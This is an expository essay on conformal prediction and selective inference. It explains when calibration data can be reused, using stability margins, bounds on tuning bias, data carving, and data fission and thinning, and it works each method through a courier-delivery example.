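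A third option replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is the true answer, and the method drops a candidate when its e-value reaches 1/α. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, regardless of how they depend on one another, so averaging introduces no factor of 2. *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (2026) calls this an important advantage over the p-value version of cross-conformal prediction. However, the guarantee relies on Markov's inequality, which is usually loose and tends to make the sets larger.

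For the courier firm, none of these methods beats the best split, which averaged ±22.0 minutes with proven 90% coverage and a single model fit, or full conformal prediction, at roughly ±20 minutes. Holding out each delivery in turn is worthwhile if the firm accepts proven coverage of 80% and relies on the 90% the method usually achieves. The intervals are then about ±20 minutes and take 100 model fits, or one if the model is least squares.

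## The case for reusing data when the error from reuse can be bounded

The courier firm's interval from training errors was ±13.8 minutes when it needed to be ±19.7. If the firm could prove that reuse never shortens an interval by more than a known amount, it could add that amount, train on every delivery and still promise 90% coverage. Statisticians have derived bounds of this kind for two forms of reuse. The error from calibrating on training data depends on how far a single observation can move the model. The error from choosing a model or its settings on the calibration data depends mainly on the number of options and the number of calibration points.

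### A margin for stability

A learning algorithm is stable if adding, removing or changing one training point barely changes its predictions. *Stable Conformal Prediction Sets* (Ndiaye, 2021) uses this property to avoid the refitting that full conformal prediction needs for every candidate answer. The method adds the new case to the training data with a single guessed answer and fits the model once. It needs a bound τᵢ on how much each case i's score could change if the guess were replaced by any other answer. The user adds τᵢ to each old score, takes the usual quantile, and adds the new case's τ to the result.

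A firm with 1,000 new parcels a day would still need 1,000 fits, because each parcel joins the training data in turn. Lee and Zhang (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction*, reduced this to one fit for all of them:

1. Fit the model f to the n old observations and compute their training errors Sᵢ = |Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)|.
2. For each new case, find numbers τᵢ that bound how much the error at observation i can change when the new case joins the training data, whatever its answer. Find the same bound, τ, for the error at the new case itself.
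3. Take the k-th smallest of the sums Sᵢ + τᵢ, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as before, and call it Q.
4. Report the interval f(x) ± (Q + τ).

The proof compares f with the model that full conformal prediction would fit if the training data also included the new case with its true answer. Under that second model, the new case's error is at most the k-th smallest old error with probability at least 1−α. By stability, each old error under the second model is at most Sᵢ + τᵢ, so the k-th smallest is at most Q. Stability also ensures that the new case's error under f exceeds its error under the second model by at most τ, so it is at most Q + τ. The interval therefore covers the true answer with probability at least 1−α for any sample size and any distribution. The margins τᵢ are needed because the old errors may be too small, since f trained on those cases. The margin τ allows for a larger error on the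 new case, which f did not train on.

### What the margin costs

For the guarantee to hold, τ must come from a proof about the algorithm. Lee and Zhang derive it for regularised regression, which minimises the average loss on the training data plus a penalty on large weights:

τᵢ = 2γνᵢ(ρ + ρ̄) / (λ(n+1)).

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, and γ is 1 when the score is the absolute error. The constant νᵢ bounds how fast the prediction for case i changes with the weights, while ρ and ρ̄ bound how fast the loss on the new case and on the average old case changes with the weights. The margin shrinks as n grows or the penalty gets stronger, and grows with the size of the features.

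Suppose the courier firm fits a linear model with a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for errors beyond a cut-off of ten minutes. It adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², where w is the vector of weights. With 30 standardised features, νᵢ is typically about √30, and ρ is about √30 times the cut-off. The margin τ is then about 12/λ minutes, and the interval widens by 2τ on each side. With λ = 1, the correction adds 24 minutes to each side, and the penalty cuts the weights to half their unpenalised values or less. With λ = 10, the correction is only 2.4 minutes, but the weights fall below a tenth of their unpenalised values and the model hardly uses what the firm knows about a parcel. The best split gave ±22 minutes with neither the correction nor the penalty.

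At 10,000 deliveries and λ = 0.1, the correction is again about 2.4 minutes and the penalty shrinks the weights by only about a tenth. But a firm with that much data could set aside 1,000 deliveries with almost no loss. The bound must hold for the worst possible answer for the new parcel, so it is much larger than the typical effect of one delivery. Ndiaye likewise reports that the method loses precision in small samples.

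An unpenalised least-squares fit has no finite τ, because an extreme enough answer for the new case can move the weights arbitrarily far. Ndiaye avoids this for squared losses by considering only answers between the smallest and largest observed ones. A new answer falls outside that range with probability at most 2/(n+1), so with 100 deliveries the restriction can lower coverage by up to two percentage points.

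Published experiments look favourable to reusing data. Ndiaye tested absolute-error regression with a ridge penalty on real data sets and found intervals often close to those of full conformal prediction, in a twentieth to a thirtieth of the computing time. Lee and Zhang simulated 100 observations with 100 features and compared their method with a split of 70 training and 30 calibration points. All methods reached the 90% coverage target, and theirs gave shorter and less variable intervals than the split. They found the same on house prices in 506 areas of Boston and on diabetes progression in 442 patients.

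The simulations used the same penalty for every method, which favours stable methods. The features had an average squared length of 1, and the penalty was ‖w‖². These settings make τ about 0.02, small next to the noise's standard deviation of 1, but they also shrink the fitted weights to less than 2% of the true ones. A model that learns so little loses almost nothing by training on 70 points instead of 100, so the split method's disadvantage must have come mostly from having only 30 calibration points. Someone who splits the data doesn't need τ and could have chosen a much lighter penalty.

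Lee and Zhang also tested the method on hiring records for 215 people, choosing whom to shortlist while limiting the share of wrong choices. Their version found more of the suitable candidates than a version that set aside 30% of the data for calibration.

### Stochastic gradient descent, neural networks and forests

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts the weights after looking at one observation at a time. If the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley, Lee and Zhang's bound is

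τᵢ = Rηγνᵢρ,

where R is the number of passes through the data and η is the step size. Leaving out an observation removes one small step from each pass. Replacing an observation can turn a step around, so Ndiaye's version needs a margin twice as large. For fixed R and η this margin does not shrink as the data grow. Shorter training keeps it small, but a model that trains briefly may also learn little.

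Neural networks do not have convex losses. Lee and Zhang prove a bound for them too, replacing R with

R⁺ = κ + κ² + … + κᴿ, where κ = (1 + ηφ₁)(1 + ηφ₂)…(1 + ηφₙ),

and φᵢ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes for observation i. Take 30 passes, a step size of 0.001 and every φᵢ equal to 1. With 100 observations, R⁺ is about 200 instead of 30. With 400 observations it is about 490,000, and the interval is useless. The bound allows each step to amplify the differences that earlier steps created, so it grows exponentially with the number of steps.

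Lee and Zhang found that real networks are far more stable than this. They used the convex formula anyway for a small network with 20 hidden units, and coverage stayed close to the target on both data sets. They recommend that practitioners do the same, but the resulting interval has no proven coverage. Ndiaye warns that the method is unsafe when a model's stability bound is poorly known, and considers data splitting more flexible for such models.

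Bagging averages many models, each fitted to a random resample of the data, and random forests are the best-known example. Lee and Zhang's bound for bagging assumes only that all predictions lie in a range of known width. If each resample is as large as the data set, τ is about 66% of that width, which is too large to be useful. With resamples of 10 drawn from 100 observations, τ is still 16% of the width.

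### Stability that holds most of the time

A bound that must hold for every possible answer is bound to be pessimistic. Barber and colleagues use a condition that only has to hold with high probability for data from one distribution. An algorithm has (ε, ν) out-of-sample stability if removing one training point changes the prediction for a new case by more than ε with probability at most ν. They prove that the plain jackknife, widened by ε on each side, then has coverage of at least

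1 − α − 2√ν.

When jackknife+ intervals are widened by 2ε, their coverage is at least 1 − α − 4√ν. If the density of the answer given the features never exceeds a constant c, the user can drop the widening and lose at most another 2εc of coverage for the jackknife, or 4εc for jackknife+.

The square root comes from Markov's inequality. Full conformal prediction with leave-one-out scores is valid, and the jackknife differs from it only in that its n models never train on the new case. Stability implies that, on average, at most a fraction ν of the n errors differ noticeably between the two methods. By Markov's inequality, this fraction exceeds √ν with probability at most √ν. Coverage can therefore fall by up to √ν because that fraction of the errors has changed, and by up to another √ν because a larger fraction has changed in some data sets.

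Nearest-neighbour regression predicts the average answer of the K most similar training cases, so removing a training point changes the prediction for a new case only if that point is one of the K. This happens with probability K/n, so the algorithm has ε = 0 and ν = K/n for any distribution, however accurate its predictions are. With K = 5 and n = 2,000, 2√ν is 0.1, and the jackknife's guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 80%. The stability bound for jackknife+ is 70%, below the 80% it guarantees without assuming stability. With 100 deliveries, the jackknife's bound is 45%, and raising it to 89% takes 200,000.

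These figures are lower bounds, and actual coverage is usually near the target. For small samples the bounds are too low to justify quoting 90% coverage, but they show that with plentiful data the jackknife cannot fail completely on nearest neighbours the way it does on the memorising algorithm.

Calibrating on ordinary training errors requires a stronger property, which Barber and colleagues call in-sample stability. Removing a training point must barely change the prediction for that point. The nearest-neighbours method lacks this property. With K = 5, each training point is one of its own five neighbours, so its training error is four-fifths of the difference between its response and the average response of the other four. Ridge regression has both properties, while the lasso and similar methods cannot have in-sample stability in general. If an algorithm has both, the interval from training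 errors, widened by 2ε, covers with probability at least 1 − α − 4√ν.

Liang and Barber (2023) show in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* that, for slightly widened jackknife+ and full conformal intervals, stability also limits how far the coverage of a predictor built from a particular training set can fall below the target.

### Stability is hard to test

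For a complicated algorithm, a firm might hope to measure stability instead of proving it. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) studies tests that run the algorithm on data sets the tester chooses and examine the predictions, without knowledge of how the algorithm works. For every algorithm and every distribution, the test should declare an unstable algorithm stable at most, for example, 10% of the time.

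Their simplest test divides the data into batches of n. In each batch it fits the model with and without the last point, and checks whether the two predictions for a fresh case differ by more than ε. It declares the algorithm stable if few batches show a change. This seems wasteful, since a tester could also resample the data or simulate more. Kim and Barber proved that none of this helps much. If κ is the number of batches the data allow, δ the highest acceptable probability of a change and δ* the true one, no valid test recognises a stable algorithm with probability above

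α × ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^κ.

Suppose α = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and the algorithm is perfectly stable, with δ* = 0. A firm that wants to train on all its 100 deliveries has one batch, so the algorithm passes the test 11% of the time, hardly more often than an unstable one would. To raise this to 82%, the firm would need 20 batches, or 2,000 deliveries. But it would then want to train on all 2,000, which would leave it with one batch again.

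The proof alters the stable algorithm so that it returns a corrupted model whenever its training data contain one particular value, which has a small probability of occurring. A tester with limited data will probably never see that value, and so cannot tell the altered algorithm from the original. Restricting the fitted models to straight lines does not help much, because the difficulty lies in the algorithm that fits them. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) extends the result to testers with limited computing power.

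These theorems do not affect algorithms whose stability follows from their construction, such as ridge regression and nearest neighbours. A tester willing to rule out strange algorithms could also learn something about stability from data, but this requires an assumption about the algorithm that split conformal prediction does not need.

### Choosing settings on the calibration data

The second form of reuse involves only the calibration data. A firm might train several models on one part of its data, compare them on the calibration set, and then use the same set to compute the threshold for the best one. The selected model tends to be one that happened to perform well on those cases, so its threshold is too low.

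Suppose the firm has nine calibration deliveries and a 90% target, so each model's threshold is its largest error. Suppose also that the models are equally good, that their errors are independent, and that the firm picks the one with the smallest threshold. With M models, coverage is then

(9/10) × (18/19) × … × (9M/(9M+1)).

With nine calibration deliveries and models whose errors are independent, coverage is 90% for one model, 85% when choosing between two and 73% when choosing among ten. Choosing among ten gives about 85% with 99 calibration deliveries and about 88.5% with 999. Real models tend to misjudge the same deliveries, so the loss is usually smaller.

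Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, call this loss tuning bias. They define the coverage gap as the distance between actual and target coverage. Tuning bias is the gap when the same data serve for tuning and calibration, minus the gap when each has its own data. For a choice among M options on m calibration points with independent draws, they prove that it is at most

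√(log(2M)/(2m)) + 1/(√(2m) × √(log(2M))).

The bound in percentage points for a few cases is:

| Options (M) | 100 calibration points | 1,000 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 5,151 | 23.8 | 7.5 | 2.4 |

The number of options has little effect on the bound because it enters through its logarithm. The bound is loose even in the first row, where there is only one option, so there is no tuning and the true bias is zero. The bound is still positive there because the proof bounds the largest difference between observed and true frequencies over all options and thresholds, which is positive even without any tuning. In the example with ten independent models and 999 data points, the actual loss was about 1.5 percentage points, against a bound of 5.2. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight without further assumptions.

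When the settings are d continuous numbers, the bound is C√((d+1)/m), where C is an unspecified constant. The bound therefore cannot give a margin for a particular data set, but it suggests that bias should rise with the number of tuned parameters and fall with the number of calibration points.

### Experiments with tuned classifiers

Zeng and colleagues tested several tuning methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with a trained network, 1,000 calibration images and a 90% coverage target. Reusing the calibration images made little difference to coverage for the methods that tune only one or two numbers. One of these, temperature scaling, fits a single number, the temperature. Another, regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), penalises labels far down the network's ranking, and tunes the strength of the penalty and the rank at which it starts.

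The loss was large for two methods with many parameters. Vector scaling fits two numbers per class, which makes 200 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. The other method, ConfTr, retrains the last layer of the network to make the prediction sets smaller. A second set of results, with 2,500 calibration images for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet, gave these biases in percentage points:

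| Tuning method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Vector scaling | 1.13 | 6.63 |
| ConfTr, last layer | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| ConfTr, last layer, label order fixed | 0.04 | 0.02 |

A bias of 21 points at a 90% target means coverage of roughly 69%. In the last row, the retrained layer had to keep each image's labels in their original order of probability. This constraint removed nearly all the bias without reducing the number of parameters, so the number of parameters alone does not reliably predict the bias. For two classes, Zeng and colleagues prove that temperature scaling has no tuning bias. When the score is one minus the probability, this is because changing the temperature leaves the scores in the same order, and the rank argument uses only their order.

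For vector scaling on ImageNet, the bias fell by about half as the calibration set grew from 6,000 to 10,000 images. A bound proportional to 1/√m, where m is the size of the calibration set, would fall by only 23%. Tuning all of the method's parameters instead of 60% of them raised the bias by more than half.

These results suggest that a third data set is not worthwhile for a firm that tunes one or two numbers on 1,000 calibration points. But all the experiments used at least 1,000 points, and a firm with only 19 or 29 has much more reason for caution. The nine-delivery example shows how much harm a choice between just two models can do.

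### Choosing among models

*Averaging of Conformity Scores for Classification* (Luo and Zhou, 2024) describes two schemes that Yang and Kuchibhotla proposed for choosing the score that gives the smallest prediction sets. "Validity first" chooses the score on one part of the labelled data and calibrates on the rest, which keeps the exact guarantee. "Efficiency first" uses all the labelled data for both steps and gives only approximate coverage. Zeng and colleagues' bound for a choice among M options covers this second scheme.

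Luo and Zhou combine scores instead of picking one, and search a grid of weights in steps of 0.01. With three scores, the grid has the 5,151 combinations in the table. Finding a threshold requires labels but measuring the size of a prediction set does not, so they also propose variants that compare set sizes on the new, unlabelled cases, with or without the labelled ones. These variants still reuse the labelled data to find the thresholds, so they also need a bound on the bias.

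*Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) also addresses data-dependent selection. The exact guarantee can still hold under reuse if the selection treats the new case like the calibration cases, as full conformal prediction does. For each candidate answer, the firm adds the new case with that answer to the calibration set. It then finds each model's k-th smallest error over all m+1 cases and picks the model with the lowest value. The choice does not depend on the order of the cases, so the chosen model's scores are exchangeable and the rank argument applies. The models stay fixed, so none needs refitting.

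Careless reuse loses coverage only when the best model's errors are close to another model's. Adding one case can move a model's k-th smallest error only to between its old (k−1)-th and k-th smallest. If the best model's k-th smallest error is below every other model's (k−1)-th, all candidate answers lead to the same choice of model, and this procedure gives the same interval as careless reuse. With nine calibration deliveries, this condition often fails because the gap between the two largest errors is wide. With 1,000, the gap is tiny, so the condition fails less often.

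*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of stability to the selection rule itself. Suppose the firm has ten intervals for the same parcel, each of which misses with probability α. Picking one uniformly at random misses with probability α. A rule that never gives any interval more than a 20% chance of being picked, twice the uniform probability, misses with probability at most 2α. The firm could choose at random among the five shortest, each with probability 20%, and build all ten intervals at 95% coverage to guarantee 90%. Always taking the shortest raises its probability of being picked from 10% to 100%, so the intervals would need 99% coverage for the same guarantee.

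Hegazy and colleagues first use selection rules from differential privacy, a field that adds random noise to protect individual records. Those rules satisfy a stricter condition than stability and can give results that are too conservative. They then design a rule that uses the stability allowance as tightly as possible. Two analysts with the same data may still choose different intervals.

### Early stopping

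Early stopping is a form of model selection, though many users of neural networks don't think of it as one. They save the network after each pass through the training data and keep the version with the lowest error on a held-out set. If they reuse that set for calibration, each saved version counts as one candidate in the selection. With 50 versions and 1,000 held-out examples, the bound of Zeng and colleagues limits the bias to 5.8 points. The true bias is probably much smaller, because successive versions make almost the same errors. Liang, Zhou and Sesia reached an optimistic conclusion in their 2023 paper, *Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping*.

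### Reuse over several stages

*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* studies chains of thresholds, where calibration data can also be reused. Its application is a line of warehouses that supply one another, where each stock level should cover enough of the demand scenarios that the earlier levels could meet. If the scores are fixed in advance, reuse is exactly valid when the case that set each threshold is then dropped. Keeping that case causes a small error, of order 1/m for m calibration cases. In one example with 40 calibration cases and two stages that should each retain half of the cases, coverage is 10/41, or 24.4%, instead of 25%.

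Reuse saves a lot of data here. With three stages and targets of 91%, 86% and 82% for meeting all the requirements so far, reuse gives finite thresholds with as few as 21 calibration cases. Using separate cases for each stage requires about 52 for the expected number of survivors to be large enough at every stage. In a simulation with ten stages and 300 calibration cases in total, separate sets produced at least one infinite threshold in about two-thirds of runs.

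If the user instead refits the score after each stage on calibration cases already seen, each reused case can take up one rank below the threshold, as when training data are mixed into the calibration set. With 20 old cases, 19 fresh ones and a 90% target, the threshold must be at position 38 of 39. In the worst case, this is the 18th smallest fresh score, the same threshold the 19 fresh cases would give alone. Without fresh cases, only an infinite threshold is safe for every possible score.

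The paper's compromise is to reuse calibration cases between refits and bring in a fresh set after each refit. Refitting on the training data alone avoids the problem. In the warehouse simulations, reusing calibration cases with scores refitted this way led to lower costs than using separate calibration sets in all six settings tested.

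## The case for dividing the information in each observation

A firm that picks the best of ten models on its calibration data and then computes the threshold from the same data gets a threshold that is too low. Scientists have the same problem when they search their data for an interesting pattern and then test it on those data. Statisticians call the study of this problem selective inference. The oldest remedy is sample splitting, which sets some observations aside, as split conformal prediction does. Newer methods divide the information inside each observation, so that every observation contributes to both the choice and the test.

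### The slowest of twenty drivers

Suppose the courier firm has 20 drivers with 100 deliveries each, and averages how late each driver arrives compared with the model's prediction. All 20 are equally fast. Single deliveries have a standard deviation of ten minutes, so each driver's average is pure noise with a standard deviation of one minute. The manager picks out the driver who looks slowest. The expected value of the largest of 20 such averages is about 1.87 minutes, which has an ordinary one-sided p-value of 0.031 and so is significant at the usual 5% level.

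That p-value would be correct for a driver chosen in advance. But the slowest driver fails the test whenever any of the 20 would, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The ordinary 90% confidence interval for the slowest driver's true delay contains the true value, zero, only 36% of the time.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the same kind of choice. With no real differences between the candidates, the ordinary 90% interval for the winner covered the true value in 0.85% of data sets. Coverage rose to 78% with moderate differences and 89% with strong ones, because chance affects the choice less when one candidate is far ahead.

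Choices that seem more innocent can also do harm. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (2026) considers observational studies that imitate clinical trials, in which an investigator fits several defensible regression models and reports the one with the smallest standard error. The resulting confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should, and the shortfall grows with the number of candidate models and shrinks with sample size. An investigator who finds the quality-of-life records unusable and switches to deaths, the only fallback outcome named in advance, does not necessarily have this problem.

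A correction for multiple comparisons widens all 20 intervals until they are jointly valid, but Neufeld and colleagues argue that joint validity is the wrong guarantee. In another of their simulations, one candidate had a true value of 4 and the rest had 0. The corrected 90% intervals covered the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when noise led to the wrong candidate being chosen. Neufeld and colleagues prefer conditional coverage, which requires 90% coverage among the data sets that lead to any given choice.

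Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) state the principle in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*: "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." Suppose researchers test only effects whose estimates lie more than one standard error from zero. Among the tested effects that are truly zero, the ordinary 5% test wrongly declares 16% significant. To bring that back to 5%, the researchers must raise the cut-off from 1.96 standard errors to 2.41.

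### Sample splitting and its costs

Fithian and colleagues trace sample splitting back at least to a 1975 paper by Cox. The firm could use 50 deliveries per driver to find the slowest driver, then test that driver on their other 50. The two halves are independent, so the ordinary p-value from the second half is valid however the manager used the first half to choose the driver, even by looking at a graph.

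The first drawback is a loss of power, the probability of detecting a real effect. For a driver who is truly 2.5 minutes slow, a 5% test on all 100 deliveries has 80% power if the firm named the driver in advance. With 50 deliveries, the power falls to 55%. The choice of which driver to test also becomes less reliable, because it uses only half the data.

The result also depends on which deliveries land in each half. If a driver's average over all 100 is 2.5 minutes, the average over a random 50 has a standard deviation of one minute around that figure. A test half that averages 1.5 minutes gives a p-value of 0.14, while one that averages 3.5 minutes gives 0.007.

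Splitting does not work for some problems. If a contractor sends the firm only the 20 averages, each driver is a single row, and holding out ten drivers gives no information about the slowest of the other ten. Biologists who sort cells into types by clustering have a similar problem. Clustering half of the cells does not label the other half, and labelling those cells requires the measurements that the test was going to use.

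### Data carving

In sample splitting, analysts use one part of the data to choose what to test, then test it only on the rest. Fithian and colleagues point out that the choice uses up only some of the information in the first part. With their method, data carving, analysts still make the choice on one part, but they test on all the data, conditioning only on the choice.

Suppose the courier firm tries a new route for a week and continues for a second week only if the average saving in the first exceeds 1.645 minutes. Each weekly average has a standard deviation of one minute. The average saving is 2.5 minutes in the first week and 1.5 in the second.

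- Pooling both weeks as if nothing had been chosen gives a total of 4 and a p-value of 0.002. This is too small, because the firm would have dropped the route after a poor first week.
- Sample splitting uses the second week alone and gives 0.067.
- Data carving considers only the cases in which a useless route saves more than 1.645 minutes in the first week. The total reaches 4 in 3.6% of them, so the p-value is 0.036.

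The carved p-value is lower than the split one because a first week of 2.5 minutes is stronger evidence than the fact that it exceeded 1.645. The amount of evidence left after selection depends on how narrowly the observation passed the cut-off. Fithian and colleagues work through a case with two observations and a cut-off of 3. If the true mean is far above 3, the first observation nearly always passes, so passing is weak evidence about the mean and almost all of the observation's information remains. Sample splitting then gives an interval about 41% longer than necessary. If the true mean is far below 3, an observation that passes will lie just above 3 whatever the mean's exact value, so carving gains almost nothing over splitting.

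They also prove that tests based on splitting are inadmissible under fairly general conditions, for normal data and other exponential families. That is, another test has the same error rate, at least as much power against every alternative, and more against some. In the route example, the total of the two weeks contains all the evidence about the saving. Savings of 2.5 and 1.5 have the same total as savings of 1.9 and 2.1, but the 5% split test rejects only in the second case, where the second week exceeds 1.645. The two cases differ only by noise, so a test that treats them differently can be improved.

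A simulation had 100 observations and 200 variables, seven of which mattered. The lasso selected variables using some or all of the observations. The table shows the share of runs in which it found all seven, and the power of the later tests in those runs.

| Rows used for the choice | Found all seven | Power, splitting | Power, carving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 93% | 99% |
| 75 | 68% | 47% | 97% |
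| 100 | 99% | no rows left | 80% |

Splitting after 75 rows leaves 25 rows to estimate about 16 coefficients, so its power drops sharply. Carving keeps the better choice of variables and loses little power. These simulations treated the error variance as known. The paper's conclusions did not change when the errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution.

The last row shows what happens when all the data are used to make the choice. The test for the slowest driver then compares that driver's average with the runner-up's. If the slowest driver averages 2.5 minutes and the runner-up 1.2, the p-value is 0.054. If the runner-up averages 2.4, the p-value is 0.76, because the choice was nearly a tie and almost no information remains for the test. The review by Neufeld and colleagues cites a proof that intervals of this kind have infinite expected length. Setting aside even a few rows avoids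 this when the rows are independent draws from one source.

Carving also requires the analyst to write down the selection rule and compute, or simulate, how the data behave given the rule's outcome, so informal plotting and outlier removal do not qualify. *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) proposes a carving method that needs no explicit description of the selection event. But for many common rules, analysts still have to do the calculation anew.

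### Splitting a single number

Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Data fission*, keep the freedom that sample splitting allows but divide each observation instead of dividing the rows. Let X be normal with unknown mean μ and known variance σ². Draw Z, independent noise with mean zero and the same variance, and choose a positive number τ. Then form

f = X + τZ and g = X − Z/τ.

The analyst makes any choice using f and tests it with g. Both contain X, so one might expect them to rise and fall together. Their covariance is

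Var(X) − (τ × 1/τ)·Var(Z) = σ² − σ² = 0,

since the cross terms between X and Z vanish. The added noise pushes the two copies in opposite directions, by exactly enough to cancel what they share. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so a test on g is as valid as a test on new data. Neither copy reveals X, but together they do, because f + τ²g = (1 + τ²)X.

The variances of f and g are σ²(1 + τ²) and σ²(1 + 1/τ²). The information that a normal variable carries about its mean is one over its variance, so f holds a share 1/(1 + τ²) of the information in X and g holds the remaining τ²/(1 + τ²). With τ = 1, each gets half. The share in f, which is used for the choice, is 80% with τ = 0.5 and 20% with τ = 2.

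This solves the contractor's problem. Suppose a driver's average is 2.5 minutes, τ = 1 and the computer draws Z = 0.6. The copy for choosing is 3.1 and the copy for testing is 1.9, with a standard deviation of 1.41 minutes. If 3.1 is the largest of the 20 first copies, the firm tests this driver with the second copy and gets a p-value of 0.09. The second copy is as precise as an average over 50 held-out deliveries, although the firm has no data on individual deliveries. Fission shares a drawback with sample splitting, because another analyst would draw a different Z and might choose a different driver.

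Counts divide even more simply. Let X be the number of parcels lost at a depot in a year, and suppose it follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. For each lost parcel, toss a coin that lands heads with probability p. Let A be the number of heads and B the number of tails. The probability that A = a and B = b is

[e^(−μ) μ^(a+b) / (a+b)!] × [(a+b)! / (a! b!)] × pᵃ(1−p)ᵇ,

which rearranges to

[e^(−pμ) (pμ)ᵃ / a!] × [e^(−(1−p)μ) ((1−p)μ)ᵇ / b!].

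The joint probability of A and B is the product of two Poisson probabilities with means pμ and (1−p)μ, so A and B are independent. A contains a share p of the information about μ. The split doesn't require knowing a variance, because a Poisson distribution has only one parameter.

*Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) generalized this to families in which the sum of two independent members is also a member. An observation from such a family could have arisen as a sum of two parts, so the method draws one part from its distribution given the total and keeps the remainder as the other. Gamma, binomial and negative binomial data can be thinned this way, and can be split into more than two parts to make folds for cross-validation. For normal data, thinning is the same as fission with the two copies rescaled.

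A variable that is only ever 0 or 1 cannot be the sum of two independent parts that both vary, because such a sum takes at least three values. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) proves that no other way of recombining independent parts works either. Leiner and colleagues instead flip each 0 or 1 with a known probability, use the flipped data to choose what to test, and test it using the distribution of the original data given the flipped copy. The two parts are then dependent, which makes the calculations harder. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2024) gives guidance on these calculations, mainly for logistic regression.

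### Where it beats splitting the rows

When all rows are equally informative, dividing the information within each row brings no gain over dividing the rows into two sets. In the 2023 thinning paper, simulations with 100 such rows and 20 variables gave nearly identical results for the two methods. Dividing each row helps when a few rows matter much more than the others.

Suppose half of the firm's information about how delivery time rises with distance comes from one trip to a remote village. If the deliveries are split at random, the half with that trip holds 75% of the information and the other half holds 25%. Thinning always leaves 50% for the test. Interval width is proportional to one over the square root of the information, so the interval from splitting is 12% wider on average than the one from thinning, and 41% wider when the trip falls in the half not used for the test.

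Leiner and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 16 observations, 20 variables and one observation far more influential than the rest. Fission and splitting both kept the share of wrong intervals at the promised level, but fission gave clearly shorter intervals and found the right variables more often. The two performed about equally when samples were larger and influence was more even, so the case for dividing each observation is strongest in small data sets with uneven influence.

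### The noise has to be known

The covariance of f and g is zero only because Z has the same variance as X. Suppose the firm believes its drivers' averages have a standard deviation of 1 minute, but the true figure is 1.2. With τ = 1, the covariance is then 1.44 − 1 = 0.44 and the correlation is 0.18, so some of the luck that made a driver look slowest in the first copy carries over to the second. If 20 drivers are equally fast, the 5% test gives a false alarm for the one who looks slowest about 12% of the time. The wrong standard deviation would give about 7% without the carry-over.

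Assuming too much noise makes the copies negatively correlated instead. Negative binomial and gamma data have the same problem, since thinning them requires knowing another parameter. *Decomposing Gaussians with Unknown Covariance* (2024) proves that dividing a single normal observation into independent parts requires knowing its covariance. With many observations, an analyst can estimate the variance first, but validity is then approximate.

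*Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) notes that the normal and negative binomial versions of these methods both need a scale parameter. This parameter is hard to estimate after clustering, because an estimate that pools cells of several real types includes the differences between types as noise. To avoid this, the analyst would already need to know the clusters they are trying to find.

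In their review, Neufeld and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 real blood cells of one known type, which they divided into two clusters before testing 1,000 genes for differences between the clusters. If the cells are all alike, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Using the same data to form the clusters and test the genes gave far too many small p-values. Poisson and negative binomial thinning gave fewer, but still too many, probably because the counts did not follow the assumed distributions. Fission did slightly better. Using all the data to choose the clusters and then conditioning on them gave p-values that were reasonably close to evenly spread, although small changes in how the team built the test set spoiled that result. Some of the excess small p-values could reflect real differences, since the cells may not have been perfectly alike.

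### Recent work

One line of research combines added noise with carving. The analyst makes the choice on a noisy copy of the data, then tests with all the original data, conditional on that choice. In simulations with regression trees, which group similar cases and estimate a mean for each group, the review found that this gave shorter intervals than splitting or thinning for the same quality of grouping. Sample splitting sometimes gave an infinite interval because no held-out case fell into a group. According to the review, a very small amount of noise is enough to prevent the extreme widths that come from using all the data for the choice. Unlike plain thinning, however, this method needs a new calculation for every selection rule.

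Other work relaxes the assumption about the noise. Many statistics are nearly normal in large samples even if the observations are not, so an analyst can thin the statistic instead of the data. *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) thins the score, the slope of the function that the fit optimises. These guarantees hold only in the large-sample limit, so they are weaker for the small data sets where dividing observations helps most.

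*Thinning a Wishart Random Matrix* (2025) shows that analysts who have only a table of covariances, and not the normally distributed data behind it, can still turn that table into several independent data sets and cross-validate on them. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) describes the existing methods as a patchwork and extends a single approach to a wider range of selection problems.

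### How far this carries over to prediction sets

A selective test or interval concerns a parameter, such as one driver's true average delay, and the interval shrinks towards a point as deliveries accumulate. A prediction set concerns the next delivery, whose delay includes noise that more data can't remove. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeable data, whereas fission requires knowing the family of the noise distribution and often its variance. Thinning also doesn't provide a separate way to get a distribution-free guarantee, because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, any method that has such a guarantee and ignores the order of the data is equivalent to a conformal one.

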